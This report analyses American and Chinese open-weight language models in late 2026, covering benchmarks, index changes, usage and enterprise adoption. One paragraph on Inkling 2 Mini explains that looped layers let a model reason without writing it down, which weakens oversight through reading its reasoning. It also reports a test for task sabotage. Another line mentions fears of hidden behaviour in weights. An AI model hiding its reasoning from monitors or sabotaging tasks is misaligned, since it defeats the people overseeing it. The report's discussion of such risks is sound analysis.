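Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. Despite its name, the model has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small. Only 17 billion are active, so it needs well under half as much computation per token as the original Inkling.

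Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 12 for the original Inkling. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement to more efficient initial training and one large run of reinforcement learning. The model trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, in several harnesses so that it wouldn't depend on the quirks of one. On many of these tasks, an AI grader assessed the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests. A model rewarded only for passing tests can learn to write code that passes but is otherwise bad.

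Before the launch, the company tested early versions on OpenCode, a coding program, under the name Fledge-Alpha. The company says the finished model follows instructions better than Inkling and checks its work without being asked.

The table shows the company's published results for coding and for AI research tasks.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
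|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 7.6% | 17.3% | 14.2% | 28.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 60.0% | 68.5% | 63.4% | 77.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 (hard) | 86.3% | 82.4% | 88.2% | – | – |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 76.2% | 85.0% | 30.8% | 87.7% |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9% | – | 31.5% | 36.8% | 30.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 5.7% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Inkling 2 Small beat Muse Spark Open on all five tests run on both, which would make it the new leader among American open-weight models, at least for coding. It beat Kimi K3 on three tests and lost on three, a good result given that Kimi K3 uses six times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Inkling 2 Small on four of five tests.

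In a longer trial, models had ten hours to speed up 69 small programs of the kind that run on AI chips. Inkling 2 Small managed 54.25 on average over four attempts. Kimi K3 managed 55.75, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 55.25, GLM-5.3 52.5 and GLM-5.2 42. GPT-6 Astra led with 63. The Chinese and American open models scored so closely that a different set of programs might well have reversed their order.

All of these figures come from Thinking Machines, which chose the tests, but its DeepSeek scores on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science agree with those Artificial Analysis got.

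When Inkling 2 Small came out, customers could use and fine-tune it only on Tinker. Thinking Machines said it would publish the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, after outside testers had finished checking the model for dangerous abilities. It's unclear whether the company met that schedule. Z.ai and Moonshot had also delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so by autumn a period of exclusive access was becoming normal in both the United States and China.

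### Inkling 2 Mini and its looped layers

Inkling 2 Mini, the fourth Inkling model, was meant for laptops. It was released with open weights on 20 November, has 26 billion parameters and takes up about 20 gigabytes. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Thinking Machines demonstration in which researchers ran the model offline on a MacBook during a flight and had it build a playable flight simulator.

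Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which means it runs some of its layers more than once. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, from first to last. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times. Each token therefore goes through 12 + (3 × 12) = 48 layers' worth of processing, but the computer has to store only 24 layers.

The loop adds little to the model's size. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion counting the looped layers each time they run. The two extra passes account for the 2 billion difference, so the looped layers must have about 1 billion active parameters and the rest of the model about 2.4 billion. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) says looping makes the model work as though it had more parameters.

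That is true of reasoning but not of knowledge. Thinking Machines also trained a research version that can run with different numbers of loops. More loops improved its results on tests of working through long texts. On problems that need many steps in sequence, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it was trained with. More loops didn't improve its scores on four tests of factual knowledge. Similarly, Inkling's main advantage over Inkling-Small was in factual knowledge. Mini partly makes up for its gaps in knowledge by searching the web, and its maker says it leads open models of its size on two search tests.

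Thinking Machines acknowledged that looping has a safety drawback. Developers often check on a model by reading its written reasoning, and a looped model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything. When it used one pass and wrote no reasoning, the research version could solve problems that take a person about 16 seconds. With three passes, this rose to 37 seconds. The written reasoning got shorter but stayed readable, and the model showed no increasing tendency to sabotage its tasks. The effect is real but small at this size, and the effect in a much larger looped model is an open question.

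Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) scores Mini at 20 on version 5 of the index. This matches Qwen 3.8 27B, which had so impressed Willison in August, and is eight points above the original Inkling, which is 37 times larger. Mini averaged about 152,000 output tokens per task to Qwen's 110,000, so the company's claim that looping reaches answers in fewer tokens doesn't hold against Qwen. But each Mini token takes much less computation. A task took Mini 9 minutes and cost $0.59, compared with 38 minutes and $3.53 for Qwen.

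For anyone who doesn't need access to the weights, OpenAI's small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, is a better choice than either, scoring 28 at $0.15 per task. Mini also lacks audio input, which had been Inkling's most distinctive feature among large open models.

### China after Kimi K3, on version 5 of the index

Chinese labs also released GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro in August, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3.1 Pro fourth among all models on 23 October and said it would be the top open-weight model once its weights were released.

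Four days later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the scale with version 5 of the index, in which office-type work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. For example, Raschka lists the French model Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average to 26. For the first time, most of the index (60%) uses questions or answers that aren't public.

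| Model | Maker | Weights | Version 5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | promised for mid-November | 31 |
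| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | closed | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines (US) | open | 20 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | open | 20 |
| **Inkling** | Thinking Machines (US) | open | **12** |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines (US) | open | 10 |

These scores date from 27 October to late November. Kimi K3 isn't in the table, but it can't have scored above 32 in October, because no model with public weights did.

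Open models in general fell further behind closed models on version 5. On the previous version, the best open model was 3 points behind the best closed model. On version 5, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best closed model, and the best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind. The next table shows where the difference came from.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Best closed model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
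|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change real software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 46% | 25.5% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research at a command line | 63% | 34% | 13% |
| CritPt v2 (hard part) | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | 72% | 45% | – |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert academic questions | 68% | 37% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete jobs at a command line | below 67% | 67% | – |

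*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, argues that open models lost points because the private questions removed gains from training for public tests, not because the models had suddenly become worse. In the US government's July tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a secret coding test than on a public one, which supports this explanation.

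But tuning can't be the whole explanation. Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new to the index, requires long, careful scientific work, and a model can do badly at that without having been tuned for any benchmark. K3.1 Pro also came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so its weaknesses were in particular areas. Tuning and weakness at scientific work probably both contributed, but the published results don't show how much each did.

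### How 41 became 12

Inkling's weights did not change between July and November, but its score fell from 41 to 25 to 12 because Artificial Analysis kept replacing the tests.

Artificial Analysis removed the banking cases, on which Inkling had beaten Kimi K2.6, before version 5. In version 5, it also dropped the office-work test, GDPval-AA, which had carried the most weight in July and was one of Inkling's better results, and a scientific coding test on which Inkling had scored 46%. It replaced them with tests on which most open models score very low, such as Terminal-Bench-Science, where most got less than 10%. It also kept only the hardest 40 of the 70 physics problems in the new CritPt set. Inkling had solved just 5% of the earlier set.

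FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and the physics problems make up 40% of version 5. If Inkling scored 5% on each, they would add only 2 points to its total. To reach 12, it would need to average about 17% on everything else, which would be weak but not absurd for a model from July.

Other models' scores fell too. Qwen 3.8 27B dropped 32 points, from 52 in August to 20 in November, while Inkling dropped 29. Inkling's score of 12 is therefore not evidence that Artificial Analysis found a fault particular to it.

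But Inkling did fall behind its peers. On the intermediate version, it scored 25, above the median of 19 for comparable open models. On version 5, Artificial Analysis puts the median for open-weight models above 150 billion parameters at 23, nearly twice Inkling's score. The new tests are harder, so the median should have fallen if the group had stayed the same. It rose instead, so stronger models must have joined the group or weaker ones left it. Inkling's decline therefore reflects both harder tests and other labs' progress. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale.

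Inkling had also become poor value. In late November Thinking Machines Lab charged $1.00 per million input tokens and $4.05 per million output tokens, down from $1.87 and $4.68 at launch but still about twice the median for large open models. Version 5's tasks are long, so an average one cost $1.35 with Inkling, compared with $1.27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55. A company that did not need to hold the weights could therefore pay slightly less for a far better closed model, so Inkling lacked the low price that usually makes up for an open model's weaker performance.

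Users who stayed with Inkling could save money by lowering its effort setting. At "high" it scored 11, one point less than at "xhigh", but used fewer than half the tokens and took 3.8 minutes per task instead of 9. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* marks the smaller model as deprecated and suggests that readers consider Inkling 2 Small.

### The gap in December

How far American open models trailed Chinese ones at the start of December depends mostly on whether the weights of Inkling 2 Small and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had been released. Moonshot had promised K3.1 Pro's by 4 November, but it is unclear whether either set came out on time. If both are public, China leads by 15 points, 46 to 31. If only Inkling 2 Small's are, China leads by one point, 32 to 31. If neither are, the American model to compare is Muse Spark Open, which can't have scored more than 32 in October and did worse than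 Kimi K3 on all five coding tests they shared. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, so the best Chinese score apart from K3.1 Pro's may now be higher than 32. There was no gap among laptop-sized models, where Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen 3.8 27B were level.

These numbers can't be compared with Inkling's ten-point deficit in July because they come from a different version of the index, so the gap is better measured in time. In July, Inkling scored slightly below Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had both come out in April. When Beam appeared in October, it matched a model from June in tests by Beam's maker. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored one point below GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in mid-August. Each time, the American model was about three or four months behind. American and Chinese labs both improved quickly over the half-year, and the gap between them hardly changed.

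Meta, by contrast, chose to delay its open release. By early August, within three weeks of Kimi K3's announcement, it had a model that scored as well as K3 on the index, but it didn't release the weights until mid-October. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had closed models that scored far above any open model from either country. Google took first place on version 5 of the index with Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, a day after that version came out. American companies could evidently have closed the gap in open weights at any point that autumn by publishing the weights of models they were already selling.

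## Who used Inkling and its rivals, July to December 2026

American open-weight models came close to some Chinese ones on tests that autumn, but most of the growth in use went to Chinese models. Public figures show very little use of Inkling, but they have large gaps. The biggest gap for Inkling is use on Tinker, where Thinking Machines expected its customers to be.

### OpenRouter's rankings

In mid-July, Chinese models held the top five places on the OpenRouter marketplace. Inkling could not have been among them because OpenRouter did not add it until 17 July, so the July ranking is a starting point for judging Inkling.

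Accounts of that ranking differ. Axios lists the makers of the top five models as Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Gordon attributes six of the top ten to those five companies and Moonshot. Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, lists Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi instead of Tencent and Z.ai. He can't be describing the same ranking, because Gordon's top ten includes nothing from Alibaba.

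Minevich may have looked at a different week in July, or he may have counted whole families of models. OpenRouter ranks each version of a model separately, which puts companies that publish many versions, like Alibaba, at a disadvantage. In early November, Alibaba's Qwen models received 5.7% of requests on OpenRouter, although none was in the top ten. Axios' list is safer for mid-July because Axios published it that week and Gordon's list agrees with it.

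Minevich ranks Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 first and mentions that Xiaomi had cut its prices by up to 99% in May, which is probably related to the model's ranking.

The next table shows the rankings through the autumn, using OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) for September, Forlini for October and a later OpenRouter ranking for November. The September figures appear to be weekly.

| Period | Most-used model | Top American open model | Inkling |
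|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 9 September | Tencent's Hy4 preview, 19.7 trillion tokens | Nemotron 3 Ultra (free version), 7th, 3.63 trillion | outside the top ten |
| Early October, open models only | a Chinese model | Nemotron, 6th | below 19th |
| 30 days to early November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 149 trillion | Nemotron 3 Ultra (free version), 10th, 18.5 trillion | outside the top ten |

The October ranks seem to count only open models, since OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna had been second overall a month earlier. The next American open model after Nemotron was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was 14 months old and ranked 19th. Inkling must have ranked below it.

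Seven of the ten most-used models in the 30 days to early November were Chinese. They processed 402 trillion of the top ten's 483 trillion tokens, or 83%. Chinese models were less dominant by number of requests. In the week of 2 November, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Qwen and Tencent received 47% of all requests, compared with 25% for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

OpenRouter as a whole was also growing quickly. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates its traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month and reports that Chinese models' volume rose sevenfold between March and August. An American model could therefore gain users there all summer and still lose share.

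### How much Inkling processed

OpenRouter's *Thinkingmachines* page gives token counts from before the Inkling 2 models joined it.

| Model | Free version | Paid version |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 334 billion | 10.9 billion |
| Inkling-Small | 176 billion | 20.6 billion |

The page doesn't show whether these counts cover a week, a month or the whole time since launch. Even if they cover a week, which would imply the heaviest use, free Inkling handled only about a tenth as many tokens as the model in tenth place in September.

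The free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra handled about 11 times as many tokens as the free version of Inkling, again assuming that Inkling's count is weekly. Both were American and free, so neither price nor nationality can explain the difference. Inkling also had a slightly higher index score and, unlike Nemotron, could read images.

The terms of Inkling's free version may explain some of it. OpenRouter warns that developers can use this version only inside agent programs and must not send it confidential information. It also warns that Thinking Machines logs their prompts and the model's answers to improve its products. A company that wanted an open model to protect its data would have had to pay for Inkling or run it itself.

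Few users paid for Inkling through OpenRouter. Free versions account for 94% of the tokens in the table. Customers of the paid version spent an average of $0.32 per million input tokens and $4.05 per million output tokens. At those prices, 10.9 billion tokens would bring in about $3,400 if they were all input and $44,000 if they were all output. Agents use many more input tokens than output tokens, so the real figure is probably nearer the low end.

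Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, sent the most traffic to paid Inkling, with 2.53 billion tokens. Because Codex normally runs OpenAI's own models, some of Inkling's few paying users may have come from a closed American model, though they could equally have been trying several open ones.

Hosting companies had little reason to keep Inkling running without steady traffic, because even the compressed version needs four to eight expensive chips. Five companies besides Thinking Machines offered the model at launch. OpenRouter's page lists one host for paid Inkling, although another, undated copy of the page lists several. DeepInfra is the only host OpenRouter lists for Inkling-Small. GLM-5.2 had nine providers the day after Z.ai published its weights.

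The clearest sign of weak demand is that Doubleword retired Inkling on 30 October, three and a half months after the model's release. Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4* page recommends Nemotron 3 Ultra as a replacement, although Nemotron was older and had scored three points lower in July. Doubleword doesn't explain its choice, but it evidently didn't expect Inkling's customers to object to an older model.

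Data from other marketplaces can show whether OpenRouter's developers are unusual. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers applications that companies run for their own customers. In June, just before Inkling's release, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, up from 11% in April. DeepSeek alone handled 22.6%. GLM-5.2 was among the most-used models two weeks after its release, so a new open model could gain a lot of traffic quickly if developers wanted it.

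Vercel also reports spending, where open models have a much smaller share than they do of tokens. They accounted for less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic received 61% with 32% of the tokens. On average, customers paid at least about 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open ones. Minevich describes a similar split on OpenRouter, where Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the spending. Chinese labs don't receive all of the money spent on their models, since American hosts run many of them.

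### What Hugging Face downloads measure

Hugging Face found that a Chinese lab had made the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026, according to Nolan. She names Thinking Machines and Meta as the most notable recent American challengers, but says their models hadn't generally matched Kimi K3's size or its appeal to developers. Hugging Face's finding covers model releases, so it isn't direct evidence of use.

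Qwen was far ahead in the number of models adapted from it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face by March, more than for any other family. Minevich puts Qwen's cumulative downloads at over a billion. Most of Qwen's influence comes from small models that a student can fine-tune on one chip, and Inkling was never going to compete for those users.

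*Thinking Machines Ships Inkling-Small* (Park, 2026) reports that Inkling-Small had about 4,000 downloads by 31 July, a fraction of Kimi K3's first-week total. The article dates the release to 15 July, but the model came out on 30 July, so 4,000 is roughly one day's total and not a sign of failure. The error is also a reason to treat the article's figures with some caution.

Raw download totals are a poor measure of how much Inkling, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were used, because they include automated requests. A test program that downloads a small model every time it starts can add hundreds of downloads a day without adding a user. The full version of Inkling is too large for this, since its 1.95 terabytes take more than four hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

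A hosting company can download Inkling once and serve thousands of customers from that copy. Someone who fine-tunes Inkling on Tinker never downloads it. For a model this large, the download count therefore excludes most users.

The download count can also include people who never use the model. Four thousand full copies of Inkling-Small, at 552 gigabytes each, would total 2.2 petabytes. It is unlikely that thousands of organisations each set aside an eight-chip server within a day, so many of those downloads were probably compressed versions, partial copies or automated requests.

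Derivative models are somewhat better evidence, because somebody had to make them. But some are only compressed copies, and companies have little reason to upload models they have tuned on private data, which is the kind of customisation Thinking Machines wanted to sell. Bridgewater's version of Qwen, for example, was valuable to the company partly because competitors couldn't have it.

### What businesses paid for

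Ramp, which provides company cards and handles bill payments, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product (Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*). A firm that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

Card payments don't show which model a firm used, so Ramp counts customers of model-serving platforms. These platforms offer hundreds of models, including open and Chinese ones.

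| Month in 2026 | Share of AI-buying businesses that paid a model-serving platform | Share of all businesses that paid Anthropic | Share of all businesses that paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.5% | – | – |
| June | 5.8% | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 6.1% | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 6.4% | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | – | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The platforms gained customers steadily, but so did Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of the platforms' customers in June were also paying at least one of those two companies. These businesses were adding cheaper models to what they already bought. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI.

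First-time buyers still went to the American labs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which covers July, says new customers were "most definitely" not switching to open or Chinese models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which covers August, says actual use of open models is probably lower than 6.4%, because the platforms that sell them also sell closed models.

Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic are one reason to think that cheap models were having more effect than the customer counts suggest. In its June analysis, Ramp argued that if the two companies had been losing much business, they would probably have cut prices broadly, and that they had not done so. Over the following two months, both announced a series of cuts. By early September, the average price per million tokens had fallen 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 to $0.68.

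Ramp doesn't attribute the slowdown in spending to open models, and the American labs were also competing with one another. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI reached 6.3% of businesses in October, up 2.2 percentage points from September. Spending on tokens still grew in October, by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. The businesses in Ramp's data had not abandoned the closed labs, but open models may have helped them pay less.

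The cloud software company Databricks found much faster growth. Its index uses anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations that send their AI requests through its gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that open-weight models' share of those organisations' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

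Ramp's and Databricks' figures can both be right because Ramp counts businesses and Databricks counts tokens. A few firms with large workloads can change Databricks' figure a lot without much changing Ramp's. Databricks' customers are also more technical than the typical firm with a company card. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If the firms moving work to open models belong to that 1%, their choices matter much more than a 6% share implies.

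Databricks was one of Inkling's launch hosts, so the fourfold rise could include Inkling, but the other models Databricks offers make a large contribution unlikely. Artificial Analysis' *Databricks* page covers nine models that the company offers, and all seven that appear in its rankings are Chinese, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The big releases between July and November were also mostly Chinese, which fits the timing of the rise.

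### Companies that built on open models

Thomson Reuters, a legal and information business, announced in August that it had built an in-house model, Thomson-1, on a system it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The model took over document-review work that had run on Claude. Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, said that a business could get good results at lower cost by starting with a strong open model and specialising it deeply.

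Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. The company says Tenet beat K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI is one of its investors.

Harvey's choice of K3 was particularly awkward for Thinking Machines, which had released Inkling's weights 12 days before Moonshot released K3's, had recommended Inkling for this kind of customisation, and shared an investor, Andreessen Horowitz, with Harvey. Harvey announced Tenet within about a month of the release of K3's weights. K3 had scored 16 points higher than Inkling on the Intelligence Index, which makes the choice understandable.

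Bridgewater's model, which Thinking Machines used to advertise Tinker, was based on Qwen. The three companies' results support the claim that a specialised open model can beat a general closed one, at least on its owner's tests, but they don't support the claim that companies would choose an American base for it. No company of comparable size appears to have announced a product built on Inkling.

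DoorDash also chose a Chinese model, Kimi, for what its technology chief, Andy Fang, calls "lower-level work" in coding. The company says the result is better and cheaper. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan he had seen many companies fine-tune open models on specialised data to make industry-specific models.

Public announcements are a biased sample. Companies that fine-tune Inkling for internal use may never mention it, and defence contractors are especially unlikely to. But companies that use Chinese models also had reasons to keep quiet in the second half of 2026, when House committees were investigating several of them, though Thomson Reuters and Harvey still announced their models.

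Moonshot wanted to make K3 easier for large companies to buy. In August it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering the model on their clouds, according to a Reuters report that Nolan relays. Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of the revenue. If the clouds charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, its share could reach $4.50, more than the full $4.05 that Baseten charged for a million output tokens from Inkling. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies hadn't agreed on who could see customers' data or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold.

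A deal would remove one of Inkling's practical advantages. Many large companies already have contracts with the three clouds and have approved them for sensitive data, so they could add K3 without vetting a new supplier. Databricks was hosting K3 and K3.1 Pro by the autumn. K3's licence requires a host of that size to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Databricks presumably has one.

### What buyers said about a model's origin

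Most buyers who spoke publicly treated a model's nationality as secondary to its price and quality. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian used GLM-5.2 to manage his calendar and email before moving to K3, which he said "just seems snappier" than Claude Fable.

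Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, uses DeepSeek to find business leads. He told the Associated Press, in the story Fortune carried, that at least 90% of people didn't need Anthropic's best models and that "we need something good enough". Unlike some buyers, Krikorian and Meinhold were free to choose Chinese models.

Airbnb was more careful about origin, using Chinese models only through approved American providers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* describes how an American cloud may run a Chinese model on NVIDIA or AMD chips while another company customises it. This arrangement may satisfy a buyer who worries mainly about where data goes.

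American hosting doesn't help a buyer who fears that the weights contain hidden behaviour, or whose customers forbid Chinese technology. Minevich, who thinks a ban would be a mistake, accepts that caution is right for sensitive government and defence work. He also says concerns about data already limit the use of Chinese companies' own services in regulated Western industries. Ramp expects trust to help OpenAI and Anthropic keep their customers.

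The US Departments of Energy and War signed up Reflection AI in May, months before it unveiled a model. They evidently wanted an American open-weight supplier enough to commit before seeing its test scores.

A model's country of origin therefore seems to have mattered mostly to organisations that used it to rule models out before comparing them. Other organisations needed an American model to be cheaper or more capable than its rivals, and Inkling was neither.

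### What Inkling took from Chinese models

A rough upper limit is possible for OpenRouter. The four versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small processed about 542 billion tokens between them. The eight Chinese models in the September top ten processed 63.6 trillion. Suppose that Inkling's figure covers only one week, and that every one of its tokens would otherwise have gone to a Chinese model. Inkling would then have taken the equivalent of

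0.542 ÷ 63.6 = 0.9%

of those eight models' traffic. The true share was probably much smaller, because the Inkling count may cover a longer period, and because most of the tokens were free and many must have come from developers who were just trying it out.

Use on Tinker and on companies' own servers could be larger, but it seems very unlikely to equal even a tenth of those Chinese models' weekly traffic. That would take about 6.4 trillion tokens a week, nearly twice what free Nemotron handled. Cloudflare's listing for Inkling, which connects to Tinker's own service, describes it as meant for low-traffic testing and internal use rather than heavy production work.

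Tinker is still the most likely place for Inkling to have replaced a Chinese model, since customers who would once have fine-tuned Qwen there can now choose Inkling instead. Alibaba would lose no sales from such a switch, because the Qwen weights were free. It would lose only some influence over what developers build on, and a few switches would make little difference because more than 100,000 models are already derived from Qwen.
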